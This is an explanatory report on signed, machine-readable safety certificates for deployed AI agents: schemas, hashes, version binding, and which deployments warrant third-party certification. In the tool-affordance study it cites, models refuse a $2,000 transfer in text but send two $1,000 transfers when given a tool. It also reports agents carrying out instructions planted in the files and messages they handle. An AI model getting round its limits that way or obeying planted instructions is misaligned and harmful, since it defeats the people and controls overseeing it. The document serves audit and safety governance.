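# Machine-readable safety certificates for deployed AI agents, and their use in audit and compliance

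## What a machine-readable safety certificate for an AI agent is

A machine-readable safety certificate for an AI agent is a signed file that software can read. It records what a particular agent may do, which safety properties someone claims for it, what evidence supports those claims and when the claims expire. An AI agent is a system built on an AI model that plans and takes actions through tools, such as a payment system or a web browser, with limited human involvement. There is no single standard for these certificates. Researchers and companies have proposed formats that cover some of what a certificate needs, and much of the rest comes from older practice in software, auditing and product regulation.

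Suppose a payments company asks a bank to let its AI agent into the accounts of customers they share, so that the agent can pay their bills. The bank's risk officer wants to know whether this agent can send more than $1,000 out of an account in a single transfer, and what happens if it tries. A certificate that would help her might look like this (the company and all the details are fictional):

```json
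{
  "certificate_id": "example-0147",
  "issuer": "Example Payments Ltd (self-declared)",
  "deployment": "Bill-paying agent for retail customers, United States",
  "covered_version": {
    "model": "model-x 4.1",
    "configuration_hash": "sha256:9f2c...e71a"
  },
  "tools": ["read_balance", "read_bill", "transfer"],
  "limits": [
    "No transfer above 1,000 USD",
    "No splitting of a larger payment into several transfers"
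  ],
  "human_approval": "Customer confirms the first payment to any new payee",
  "claims": [
    {"id": "C1",
     "text": "The payment system blocks every transfer above 1,000 USD",
     "evidence": "E1"}
  ],
  "evidence": [
    {"id": "E1",
     "type": "test report",
     "result": "600 requests, 9 attempts above the limit, 0 completed",
     "file_hash": "sha256:41bb...07d3"}
  ],
  "valid": {"from": "2026-12-01", "until": "2027-03-01"},
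  "signature": "MEUCIQ..."
}
```

She finds most of her answer in the limits, the claims and the evidence. The company forbids transfers above $1,000, and its payment system blocks them. In 600 test requests, the agent attempted nine such transfers, and none went through. She can also see that the company forbids splitting a large payment into several small ones, but the file contains no claim or test for that rule. She would be right to ask about it before opening the accounts.

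### Why the certificate covers a deployment and not a model

The certificate applies to a deployment, meaning one agent together with its model, instructions, tools, permissions and human oversight, running for a stated purpose in a stated setting. The same model behaves differently when the things around it change, so certifying it once for every agent built on it would be cheaper but unreliable.

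In *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents*, Yu, Carroll and Bentley (2026) tested this with a bank rule much like the one above. They simulated a ledger with a limit of $1,000 per transfer and a ban on splitting, and sent routine transfer requests to two models, Llama 3.1 and Mistral 7B. The prompts and rules were the same in every condition, but in one the models could only write text, and in the others they also had a transfer tool. With text only, Llama 3.1 never gave an answer that broke the rules, and Mistral 7B broke them in at most 18% of cases for any type of request. With the tool, Llama 3.1 made or attempted forbidden transfers in up to 85% of cases and Mistral 7B in up to 76%. In one example, the model refused in text to move $2,000 but, when given the tool, sent two transfers of $1,000, which the fictional certificate forbids but does not test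 for.

A model without a transfer tool cannot make a forbidden transfer, so the experiment compares what models write with what they do. Both models are old by now, so their exact rates are little guide to a current system. But newer models also behave differently depending on their surroundings. In *HarnessRisk*, Bai, Duan and colleagues (2026) planted malicious instructions in the files and messages that agents handle. The model GLM-5.2 carried them out in 54.7% of runs inside one agent program and 12.6% inside another.

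The effect of a model's surroundings on its safety varies, and an average can hide that variation. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, Gringras (2026) ran six leading models through 60,112 scored tests of bias, truthfulness, needless refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). The models answered both directly and inside three kinds of scaffold, the software that organises a model's work into steps. Two scaffolds changed the average safety score by less than one percentage point. The third, which cuts a question into pieces for separate workers and merges their answers, lowered it by 7.3 points and often dropped the answer options from multiple-choice questions. Individual models' scores changed much more. On the sycophancy test, the third scaffold lowered Claude Opus 4.6's score by 16.8 points and raised Llama 4's by 18.8. These were question-and-answer tests, so they bear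 less directly on an agent that moves money than the ledger experiment does, but both support Gringras's conclusion that each configuration needs its own test.

*Toward a Principled Framework for Agent Safety Measurement* (2026) includes the model, its decoding method, the prompt, and the agent's tools and environment in the configuration. *Boiling the Frog* (2026) likewise treats safety as a property of a model working through particular software in a particular environment. A certificate should also list permissions and human approvals, since they determine which of the agent's attempted actions take effect.

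### The basic terms

A schema formally specifies which fields a file must have and what values they may take. Software can quickly check a certificate against its schema and reject one that lacks an expiry date, for example. *Policy Cards* (Mavračić, 2025) provides such a schema for the rules a deployed agent must follow. It requires every rule to have one of three effects: allow, deny or escalate to a person. A file that gives "usually allow" as an effect fails the check. The check doesn't assess whether a rule is sensible, so a foolish rule in the right format still passes.

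A cryptographic hash is a short string that software computes from a file. The same calculation on the same file always gives the same string. Changing a single character in the file produces a completely different string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The certificate above contains hashes of the agent's configuration and the test report, both labeled "sha256" after the method used. They let anyone with access to the configuration detect a later change to it, and they prevent the company from quietly replacing the test report with a better one.

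A digital signature ties a file to whoever holds a secret key. The signer's software computes the signature from the file's hash and the secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, by Staufer, Feng and colleagues, reports that OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signs each request it sends to a website, and the website can check the signature against a published key to confirm where the request came from. A valid signature on a certificate shows that the holder of the key signed it and that nobody has altered it since, but not that its contents are true.

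Readers of a certificate need evidence for its claims. A claim is a statement about the deployment that can be true or false, and evidence is the test result, log or argument offered for it. Companies sometimes publish claims without evidence. HubSpot, whose Breeze product lets businesses set up their own agents, reports that an outside firm carried out penetration testing (a simulated attack), but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results. Evidence can also be too weak to establish a claim. In the fictional certificate, 600 requests without a completed breach do not establish that the payment system blocks *every* transfer above the limit.

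The issuer signs the certificate and vouches for its contents. A relying party is anyone who acts on the certificate. In the example this is the bank, but it could also be an auditor, an insurer, a regulator, a website or another agent. A certificate is self-declared if the company behind the agent signs it, and third-party if an independent body does.

Other industries use both kinds. Arnold, Bellamy and colleagues (2018), in *FactSheets*, cite US product-safety rules, under which manufacturers can in many cases declare their own products compliant but must have children's products tested in a laboratory that the regulator accepts. They wanted AI suppliers to begin with voluntary self-declaration, because compulsory outside checks against immature requirements might hold back a young industry. Since a supplier could then choose tests on which its product does well, they proposed standardising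 the metrics and test conditions precisely enough for customers to repeat the tests themselves.

### The documents it descends from

FactSheets belong to a family of documents that researchers proposed around 2018, as reports of biased and faulty machine-learning products grew. The first was the datasheet for datasets, in which a dataset's publisher records where the data came from, its main characteristics, possible biases and suggested uses. A datasheet does not cover how a model trained on the data performs.

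*Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018) proposed publishing a model card, a record of one to two pages, with each released model. The card's nine sections include basic details, intended use, test data, results, ethical considerations and caveats. The paper particularly recommends separate results for different groups of people, for example by age, sex or skin type, and for combinations of these. Its two sample cards cover a detector of smiling faces and a detector of toxic comments. Both models only classify their inputs, and the template has no place for tools, permissions or human approvals.

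The FactSheet proposed by Arnold and colleagues has a wider scope because it covers a finished AI service. A speech translation service may chain several models together, and they noted that a system built from safe components can still be unsafe. A FactSheet has sections on purpose, performance, safety, security and provenance, so it is the closest of these documents to a certificate. But they had in mind services that return an output for a software developer to use. An agent acts on its own output, and a FactSheet does not set out which actions the agent may take.

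System cards, which leading AI companies publish with major releases, describe the risks and safeguards of a whole system. Some are very detailed. In *AI Transparency Atlas*, Mamirov, Azmain and Wang (2025) single out OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5 for its safety tests by outside organisations and Anthropic's for Claude 4.5 for its coverage of risks from agents. They also complain that many system cards are too general to act on, and that others are incomplete or make little sense to an outside auditor. Even a very good system card cannot cover tools and permissions that a bank or hospital adds afterwards.

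Mavračić objects that model, data and system cards describe a system without setting the rules it must follow while running. A certificate has to contain both the description and those rules. It also draws on the safety case, a structured argument from evidence that a system is safe enough for a given use.

### How completely developers fill them in

A template helps only if people complete it, and model cards have the longest record of use. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined all 74,970 model repositories on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing AI models, as of 1 October 2022. Only 32,111 of them, about 43%, had a card, though these accounted for 90.5% of downloads. Based on a keyword search for each section, 74.3% of the cards covered training, 17.4% limitations, 15.4% evaluation and 2.0% environmental impact. Coverage was higher among the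 100 most downloaded models, at 39% for limitations and 47% for evaluation.

Effort seems to explain part of this. When a member of the team wrote proper cards for 42 popular models, each took about 40 minutes. And model-building tools automatically filled in about 85% of the few sections on environmental impact.

Cards have since become nearly universal among popular models. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) found them for 993 of the top 1,000 models on Hugging Face. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found them for 498 of the 500 most downloaded in January 2026. Popular models already had better documentation in 2022, so these figures overstate the improvement across the whole site.

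The contents have improved less. Chae and colleagues found safety-specific fields for 75.2% of their 500 models, but the text was often a general disclaimer that the model may produce harmful content, and didn't describe the tests or the conditions under which the model becomes unsafe. Cards are also hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names in 100 cards from Hugging Face and the documents for five leading models. Information on usage alone appeared under 97 different names. They recommended that developers also publish their documentation as machine-readable files with a common set of fields.

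A common format does not ensure that the fields are filled in, however. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, used an existing tool to turn public information on 97,940 Hugging Face models into AI bills of materials, which are machine-readable inventories of a model's origins, data and licences. Every file had the complete required structure, but only 16.7% contained any technical limitations and only 9.8% contained a safety-risk assessment. Nearly all had a description, but only 211 files (0.22%) had one that was more than placeholder text.

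The tool probably caused some of the blanks, since no file had an entry for intended use even though many model cards describe it. But a certificate, like these files, can pass every check against its schema and still give a risk officer almost no information.

Automation can reduce the work of writing cards. Toma and colleagues used a language model to draft cards for 48 models from the models' papers and repository files. Just over half of the drafts were entirely correct, and most of the others had only minor errors. Such a draft still depends on someone having run the safety tests.

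### What developers publish about their agents

The 2025 AI Agent Index is the fullest survey of agents. Staufer and colleagues began with 95 candidates and kept 30 prominent general-purpose products: 12 chat assistants with tools, 5 browser agents and 13 platforms for automating business tasks. Seven authors filled in 45 fields for each product, using public information up to 31 December 2025. Each annotator handled particular fields across all the agents, and at least one other person reviewed every entry. The companies had four weeks to send corrections, and four of the 30 replied with substantive comments.

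Eight of the 45 fields concern safety, which gives 240 entries across the 30 agents. The team found no public information for 135 of these entries. Information was missing most often for the business platforms (66% of entries) and least often for the chat assistants (44%). Twenty-five of the 30 agents had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no information on third-party testing.

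Only four of the agents in the AI Agent Index had a system card for the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. (Elsewhere in the paper the count is two.) According to the Index's website, 13 of the agents operate at frontier levels of autonomy, so nine of those had no published safety tests of the agent as opposed to the model. The business platforms tended to offer other assurance, such as SOC 2 (an auditor's report on a service company's controls) or certification to ISO/IEC 42001 (a standard for managing AI within an organisation).

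The Index measures what companies publish, which may differ considerably from what they do. Staufer and colleagues ran no tests, and a company that tests its agent thoroughly but keeps the results private looks the same in their data as one that never tests. One of the eight safety fields records known incidents, and a blank there may mean only that nobody has reported any. The sample also excludes specialised agents and is now almost a year old. The first AI Agent Index, which covered 67 systems up to the end of 2024, also found little information on risk management, but its selection criteria were too different for the two to show a trend. The distinction between untested and unpublished matters less than it might seem for a relying party such as a bank, which cannot weigh tests it cannot see.

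Part of the problem is that most agents in the Index run on a model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, often inside a second company's software, which a third company configures for its own use. HubSpot cannot foresee everything its customers will do with a Breeze agent, and the customers cannot inspect the underlying model. Staufer and colleagues warn that documents about the model alone may give buyers and regulators false assurance. The deployer, the company that uses the agent and is responsible for that use, is usually best placed to list the agent's tools, permissions and approvals in a certificate. For the model's behaviour, it will have to get test results from the developer or run its own tests.

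## Deciding which deployments need a certificate

Certificates take work to write and to read, so a deployer with dozens of agents has to decide which need one. The decision depends largely on how much the agent does without approval, whether anyone can undo its actions, how much loss a single action can cause, and whether it affects people who never agreed to deal with it. It also depends on how many outsiders must decide whether to trust the agent and how often the agent changes.

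### What speaks for a certificate

When an agent acts without approval, nobody catches its mistakes beforehand, so a relying party depends entirely on the agent's limits and tests. But human approval is a weaker safeguard than it may seem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers used Claude Code, the company's coding agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

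The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, and Anthropic was arguing for replacing manual approval with an automated check. But real users approve 97% of requests, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks switched off. Although most of the requests are probably harmless, a bank should ask how often its approvers refuse requests before it counts their approval as a safeguard.

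Reversibility matters because a relying party needs evidence in advance if it cannot count on repairing the damage. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), contrasts an agent that schedules meetings, and can easily reschedule them, with one that emails people outside the company. According to *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026), monitoring is not enough when a harm is irreversible and larger than a firm is willing to bear, so the firm must either withhold the permission or send the action through a separate process with its own authorisation. A certificate can show which of these the deployer has done.

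The largest loss that one action can cause depends mostly on the agent's permissions. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) proposes a standard profile for agents at financial institutions and notes that an agent with read-only access in a test environment poses a different risk from the same product with access to live systems. Knowing the largest loss also helps a deployer decide how much testing is worth paying for.

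People who never agreed to deal with an agent can't read or refuse its terms, and they may not know it is there. Staufer and colleagues found that 21 of the 30 agents in their index have no documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI, and that six present themselves to websites as ordinary browsers. Because third parties can't check an agent themselves, someone else has to do it for them. *Delegation Rights* (2026) recommends stricter certification where a mistake would harm third parties.

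A certificate saves the most work when many outsiders need the same information. A single buyer can question the deployer in a meeting. At a bank, according to Hsu and colleagues, counterparties, customers, the board and supervisors all depend on the bank's own description of its agents, and every institution uses its own vocabulary. A common format would let readers compare descriptions from different institutions.

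Frequent change is a good reason to keep a dated record of an agent, because a new model, more tools or broader credentials can take it past its old limits without anyone deciding that it should. But if an agent changes every week, an outside assessment may be out of date before the assessor signs it.

### Levels of autonomy

The best-known proposal for certifying agents concerns only the first of these features. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which a developer has designed an agent to work without its user's involvement. It describes five levels, each corresponding to a role for the user. The paper illustrates every level with the same model, tools and request, which is for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States.

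| Level | User's role | How the agent handles the request |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests searches and summarises reports on request. |
| L2 | Collaborator | User and agent edit a shared plan and divide the work. The user can take over any part of it. |
| L3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the research, asking the user for expertise and preferences along the way. |
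| L4 | Approver | The agent contacts the user only when something blocks it, such as a login page, or when it needs sign-off. |
| L5 | Observer | The agent produces the report alone. The user can read the logs and switch it off. |

Autonomy in this sense is separate from capability. An agent whose only tool is a calculator is almost harmless, even if it is highly autonomous and runs all day without supervision. The level also depends more on the deployment than on the product. Staufer and colleagues place ChatGPT Agent at L2 to L4. HubSpot's Breeze is at L1 to L3 while a business sets up an agent, and at L5 once that agent runs on automatic triggers.

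Feng and colleagues propose an autonomy certificate, a digital document that gives the highest level of autonomy at which an agent may operate with a particular model, prompts, tools and environment. A third party, such as a government institute, a non-profit evaluator or a company, would issue it. The developer would submit a working copy of the agent for private testing, along with an "autonomy case", which is structured like a safety case but must show that the agent behaves at the stated level and no higher. The issuer would run its own tests and either grant the certificate or ask for changes. Other developers and agents could read the certificate from the agent's metadata. A new tool or environment would invalidate it, though renewal after a minor update could be quicker.

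An autonomy certificate does not show that an agent is safe. An L1 agent can suggest the wrong dose to a doctor, who then prescribes it. The certificate can still support a safety argument, for example by showing that an agent will consult someone before it acts in a high-stakes setting.

It is also unclear how an issuer should measure the level. Feng and colleagues suggest giving the agent a set of tasks without help, then increasing user involvement until its success rate passes a threshold. The amount of help it needed determines its level. This method works for a competent agent that stops to ask. An incompetent agent that never asks would fail the early rounds and could receive a low level, even though it acts without supervision. For a certificate, the issuer would need to test what the agent does when nobody answers.

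### Autonomy, harm or reliance

Autonomy is a poor guide to risk, although certifying by it would have the advantage of a single scale. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), researchers had Claude score 998,481 tool calls by the company's customers for risk and autonomy, each from 1 to 10, and averaged the scores for similar actions. Retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk, while automated checks on whether computer systems were running properly scored 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. A rule based on autonomy would require a certificate for the system checks but not for the record retrieval. It would also require one for an L5 agent in a sandbox, a sealed environment where its actions affect nothing outside, even though Feng and colleagues themselves accept that L5 may be justified there.

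More autonomy can come with better protection. Hsu and colleagues define their own five tiers partly by who takes over when the agent cannot continue. In the second-highest tier, a person takes over when the agent asks, and Hsu and colleagues see the risk in that handoff. In the highest tier, nobody approves actions as they happen, but software blocks anything outside the limits. I expect some agents in the highest tier to be safer than those in the second-highest.

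A rule based on domain and possible harm, which is roughly how legal risk categories work, would require a certificate for the hospital agent. But domains are broad. "Finance" covers both an agent that sends payments and the agents at a private-banking subsidiary of OCBC, a Singapore bank, which draft memos on where clients' wealth came from for staff to check and approve. *How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) found that tools for high-stakes occupations mostly support the less dangerous tasks in those occupations, such as processing medical images rather than authorising prescriptions. An agent that can operate any website also has no fixed domain.

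Scoring the possible harm directly avoids some of this but can flag too many agents. In *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026) rate agents from 1 to 3 on twelve features, including reversibility, data sensitivity and memory. A single 3 puts an agent in the top tier, where the recommended controls include third-party validation. They chose this rule so that averaging would not hide a severe risk. But long-term memory alone scores a 3, so a meeting summariser that remembers last month's meetings is in the same tier as an agent with full authority to make payments.

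The remaining option is to certify only where an outside party has to rely on the agent. This fits the purpose of a certificate, which is to inform people who can't see the deployment, and it rightly excludes the sandboxed agent. It fails when the people at risk can't ask for a certificate. If a hospital builds its records agent in-house, there is no buyer to demand one, and the patients probably don't know the agent exists.

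Reliance and potential harm are best considered together. If nobody outside the deployer relies on the agent or could suffer from its mistakes, an internal record is enough. Otherwise, the deployer's own statement may be enough, but a third-party certificate is worthwhile when a mistake could cause serious harm that is hard to undo and falls on someone other than the deployer. Autonomy mainly affects how much evidence the certificate needs, because a more autonomous agent takes more actions without review.

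### How many deployments each rule would catch

A rule based on autonomy would cover a growing number of deployments, but in 2025 most agents worked in short stretches. *Measuring Agents in Production* (2025), a survey of 306 practitioners with 20 in-depth interviews, found that 68% of production agents run at most ten steps before a person has to intervene (cited in *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, 2026).

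People have since begun to delegate much longer tasks. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) reports that weekly users of OpenAI's Codex increased more than fivefold in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who requested at least one task that would take an experienced person over eight hours rose nearly tenfold. Each week, more than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once.

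As users gain experience, they also give agents more freedom. Anthropic found that Claude Code users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without manual approval in about 20% of sessions, while those with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. The experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends relaxing approval requirements as an agent demonstrates reliability. Under such a policy, an agent could move up a level without a change to its model or tools.

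The tools available to agents have become more powerful. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, tracked 177,436 public tools and found that tools for taking action, such as editing files or sending email, rose from 27% to 65% of downloads between November 2024 and February 2026. The number of servers offering payment tools grew from 47 to 1,578 in the last 13 months of that period. A download doesn't show that an agent used the tool, and the data exclude private tools.

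Irreversible actions still seem rare. Anthropic classified only 0.8% of its customers' tool calls as irreversible, and 73% appeared to have a person involved in some way. Claude made these classifications, often without seeing the rest of the customer's system. The share of deployments that can do something irreversible is probably well above 0.8%, because an agent that makes a thousand harmless lookups before each wire transfer adds almost nothing to the share of irreversible calls. A rule based on harm would still leave out many agents that a rule based on autonomy would include.

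### Four deployments

The four deployments below are invented, but each is of a common type.

An internal meeting summariser, which turns recordings into notes and posts them for attendees, does not need a certificate. It acts without approval, but anyone can correct a mistake, and nobody outside the company relies on the notes. Its worst likely failure is showing confidential notes to the wrong colleague, which access controls address better than a certificate would. IMDA uses this kind of agent as an example of low impact. The company should still list the agent in an internal register and reconsider whether it needs a certificate if it starts emailing notes to clients.

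A company that sells accounting software has a coding agent that can deploy changes to the live system. Engineers can quickly reverse a bad change to the code, but they may not be able to recover deleted customer records. The programmer Simon Willison, commenting on Anthropic's figures, lists accidents such as clearing a production database as one of two safety problems that coding agents still have. (The other is malicious instructions hidden in material the agent reads.)

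The company should first ask whether the agent needs this access. Dayos, a business-automation company in IMDA's case studies, lets its own IT agent handle the 60% of tickets that are low-risk and reversible, such as password resets. It keeps the agent away from the 10% that involve work such as production deployments and security changes. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure themselves. If the accounting company keeps the access, its customers have good reason to ask what data the agent can delete and whether backups would restore that data. The agent will probably change too often for an outside assessor to keep up, so the company should publish a self-declared file. A customer with much more to lose, such as a hospital, could reasonably ask for more than a self-declaration.

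A retailer's refund agent can return up to $200 at a time to the card a customer paid with. At 500 refunds a day, a trick that spreads among customers could cost $100,000 in a day, so the retailer needs a daily limit as well as a limit per refund. The retailer would bear most of that loss, and it doesn't need a certificate to learn its own agent's limits. But customers suffer when the agent wrongly refuses them, and the company that processes the retailer's card payments may want to know the limits. A short self-declared file can give the limits and explain how a refused customer can reach a person, and an independent assessment would be out of proportion to the risk.

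A payments agent at a bank sends money from customers' accounts to outside recipients, and often the money can't be recovered. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* puts this agent in a different risk tier from one that drafts internal memos, even if both run on the same model. Customers, other banks and supervisors have to rely on the payments agent, and most of them can't inspect it. In the United States, they also can't assume that the bank's usual model reviews cover it, because the federal model risk guidance issued in April 2026 excludes generative and agentic AI.

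Hsu and colleagues propose three levels of assurance for such agents: the bank's own assertion, tests in its own environment, and the same tests run by a qualified independent assessor. The bank's own tests would be enough for a trial on staff accounts with small limits. The agent should have a third-party certificate before it handles customers' money.

### The case against certifying widely

A small shop that rents its refund agent from a software vendor has no safety team and can't inspect the model. If every business partner demanded a certificate, the shop would have to pay a consultant or copy the vendor's text, from which its partners would learn nothing about the shop. The vendor could fill in most of the certificate and leave the shop to add its own limits and approvals. But requiring a certificate for every deployment would still favour large companies, which can spread the cost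 over far more transactions.

Large companies may have many agents running on one platform. BNY, a US bank, reports that 20,000 of its employees are building agents on its internal platform. Hsu and colleagues argue that separate profiles for such agents would carry little information about risk, because the platform's controls determine what each agent can reach. A compromised tool in the shared catalogue would affect every agent but would not appear in any of their profiles. They propose one profile for the platform that limits what any agent built there can do. Each agent's own profile would be largely automatic and refer back to the platform's. This would save a great deal of work, but a single breach of the platform's limits would void every profile that depends on them.

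Certificates would also mean less if every deployment had one. Feng and colleagues compare theirs to the certificates that Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, provides for websites that meet basic configuration requirements. Fraudulent websites have these certificates too, so visitors learn that the connection is encrypted but not whether it is safe to enter a card number. Model cards have also become less informative, and many now offer little more than a general disclaimer about safety. A risk officer who receives a hundred similar certificates a month may well start approving them as reflexively as programmers approve permission requests.

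Hsu and colleagues nevertheless want cheap, basic coverage of every agent, since many institutions struggle to establish which agents they are running and what those agents may do. They also warn that regulators are likely to respond crudely if a serious incident happens before a shared framework exists. An internal register of each agent's owner, tools and permissions would solve the first problem without a signature or an outside reader. MSD, a drug company with 75,000 employees, already varies its checks on agents according to their autonomy, with a quick review for the least autonomous and technical controls for the most autonomous. For this approach to work, relying parties have to accept that it is normal for a meeting summariser to have no certificate.

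## Fixing which agent is covered and when a change ends the cover

A bank that gives a certified agent access to its accounts needs to know that the agent now running is the one the issuer tested. The issuer therefore has to name every part of the deployment, record the version it tested, and decide which changes invalidate the certificate.

### Naming the parts

Saparning (2026), in *AI Deployment Authorisation*, proposes a signed licence to operate for high-risk AI systems and defines a deployment as S = (M, D, A, H, C, U). The jurisdiction, J, stays outside the brackets because the same deployment may be lawful in one country and unlawful in another. The proposal is a blueprint without a trial on a real system, but the letters make a good checklist. Here it is for the fictional bill-paying agent, with some details added:

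| Part | Meaning | Entry for the bill-paying agent |
|---|---|---|
| M | Model | Model-x 4.1, run by its developer |
| D | Data used in training and operation | The customer's balance and bills; payees kept in memory for 12 months |
| A | Actions the system can take | `read_balance`, `read_bill` and `transfer`, through version 3 of the bank's connector |
| H | Human involvement | Customer confirms the first payment to any new payee |
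| C | Controls and shutdown | Payment system blocks transfers above $1,000; an engineer on duty can switch the agent off |
| U | Intended use | Paying household bills for retail customers |
| J | Jurisdiction | United States |

A deployer that rents its model can rarely describe the training data, so under D it should refer to the developer's documents and concentrate on what the agent reads and stores.

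The checklist has no obvious place for the system instructions, the standing text that the model receives before any request, or for the agent's own code, which passes requests to the model and carries out its tool calls. Both strongly affect behaviour, so a certificate should identify them. Bai and colleagues, for example, saw the same model carry out planted instructions about four times as often in one agent program as in another.

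### Version binding, step by step

Version binding ties the certificate to exact versions of these parts. Tuan and Sanyal (2026), in *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents*, propose a signature that covers three things: a hash of the agent's code, the model version, and the version of the rule set from which the tests came. (They call the rule set an ontology, a formal description of an industry's concepts and regulations.) A change to any of the three voids the certificate. In practice, the process could run like this:

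1. The deployer freezes the agent's code, instructions, tool descriptions and permission settings.
2. Software computes a hash of each file and writes the hashes into a list, together with the model version and the rule-set version.
3. The tester runs the tests on this frozen agent and puts a hash of the list in the test report.
4. The issuer copies the list into the certificate and signs it.
5. Later, software recomputes the hashes from the running agent and compares them with the list. If one differs, the certificate does not cover what is running.

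The first version of the fictional certificate had a single hash for the whole configuration. Separate entries are more useful, because they show which part has changed:

```json
"covered_version": {
  "model": {"name": "model-x", "version": "4.1", "file_hash": "unknown"},
  "agent_code": "sha256:c81d...40fa",
  "instructions": "sha256:07be...a9d2",
  "tool_descriptions": "sha256:5e90...1b6c",
  "permissions": "sha256:e3f4...7720",
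  "rule_set": {"name": "payment-rules", "version": "2.3"}
}
```

Small settings belong in the list too. Tuan and Sanyal ran a screening agent at a Vietnamese bank in shadow mode, alongside the real process. It handled 27 new customers correctly but missed two matches against a United Nations sanctions list, because a misconfigured rule stripped the accents from Vietnamese names. Correcting that rule would change whom the agent flags without changing the model or its version number.

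The rule-set version shows whether the agent was tested against the current rules. If the United States raised the $10,000 threshold at which banks must report cash transactions, the tests would be out of date even though the agent had not changed.

Tuan and Sanyal present version binding as a design requirement. Their pilot measured how well different methods of writing tests cover the regulations, so it gives no evidence of how binding works in daily use. In a study of ordinary software, *A Large Scale Empirical Analysis on the Adherence Gap*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that tools reported different hashes for what appeared to be the same file, even when they used the same method. They blame the lack of common rules for naming files and reproducing the calculation. A certificate should therefore specify exactly which files go into each hash, and in what form. Otherwise a relying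 party may get a mismatch when nothing has changed.

A matching hash also leaves some parts of the checklist unchecked. If the company stops staffing the engineer's night shift, H and C are weaker but every file is the same, so somebody has to report such changes.

### Parts the deployer does not hold

Binding is most reliable when the deployer holds all the files, but few deployers hold the model. According to Staufer and colleagues, only the leading labs and the Chinese developers in their index run their own models. Everyone else has to rely on the provider's version name. In its guidance on AI inventories, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) tells authors to mark a model's hash as unknown if they can't access the file. If a certificate has no model hash, the provider could alter the model without changing its name, and every entry in the certificate would still match.

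The deployer can ask the provider for a dated version that will stay fixed, and for notice before that version is retired. The deployer can also run the same test requests every day and track the failure rate. Comparing the wording of answers is less useful, since it often varies even when the model hasn't changed. Suppose an unannounced update makes a previously flawless agent attempt a forbidden transfer in 1% of test requests. The chance that 100 requests reveal the fault is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63%. With 300 requests it is about 95%. But if the fault appears only once in 10,000 requests, a run of 300 will miss it 97% of the time.

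Nine of the 30 agents in the index let the user choose among models from several providers. A certificate for such an agent should name the models the issuer tested, and the deployer should disable the others.

Tools can also change while the agent is running. Twenty of the 30 agents support the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools. An agent that uses MCP can ask a server which tools it currently offers, and the server's operator can add one the day after certification. The safest arrangement is to put a fixed list of permitted tools in the certificate and use software outside the model to block the rest. Hashing each tool's description also helps, because the model reads the description when it decides what to do, but the hash can't reveal new code on another company's server.

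A fixed list of actions is little help with an agent that browses the web, because any site may offer new actions. The certificate for such an agent has to limit kinds of action, such as logging in or paying.

An agent's memory changes whenever the agent works, so including a hash of its contents would void the certificate after the first conversation. It makes more sense to fix the rules for who can write to the memory, what the agent may store there, and when the deployer deletes it. Even then, a malicious instruction saved in memory can affect later behaviour while every hash still matches.

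Some agents start sub-agents to share the work. Under Tuan and Sanyal's design, a certificate for one agent never covers another, so the issuer has to include the sub-agents in the deployment from the beginning. The certificate could list the instructions and tools that a sub-agent may have and cap how many can run at once. The spending limit must then apply to the whole group, because ten sub-agents that can each send $1,000 can send $10,000 between them.

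### Identifiers and agent cards

A bank that receives a request from a sub-agent also needs to know where the sub-agent came from. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes an identifier for each running instance of an AI system, which is roughly one user's session. Each ID contains a unique string and attributes, which may include past incidents, test results, the system instructions, or links to other instances. If each sub-agent's ID points to the instance that started it, an investigator can trace a bad payment back to its origin.

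Chan and colleagues compare their IDs with the tail number of an aircraft, which leads to that plane's maintenance history. A certificate is more like the approval of an aircraft type, because one certificate may cover thousands of sessions. Each session's ID can link to the certificate, but an impostor can copy a genuine ID, so the bank also needs evidence that the ID belongs to the agent it is dealing with.

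They recommend limited experiments, mainly where an agent handles money or contacts people. A useful record can be short. *AICID* (2026), a later proposal for AI systems that contribute to research papers, requires only the identifier, the agent's name and type, its base model and version, its human operator, and links to its published work. The operator's name is useful in a certificate too, because a relying party needs someone to call when the agent malfunctions.

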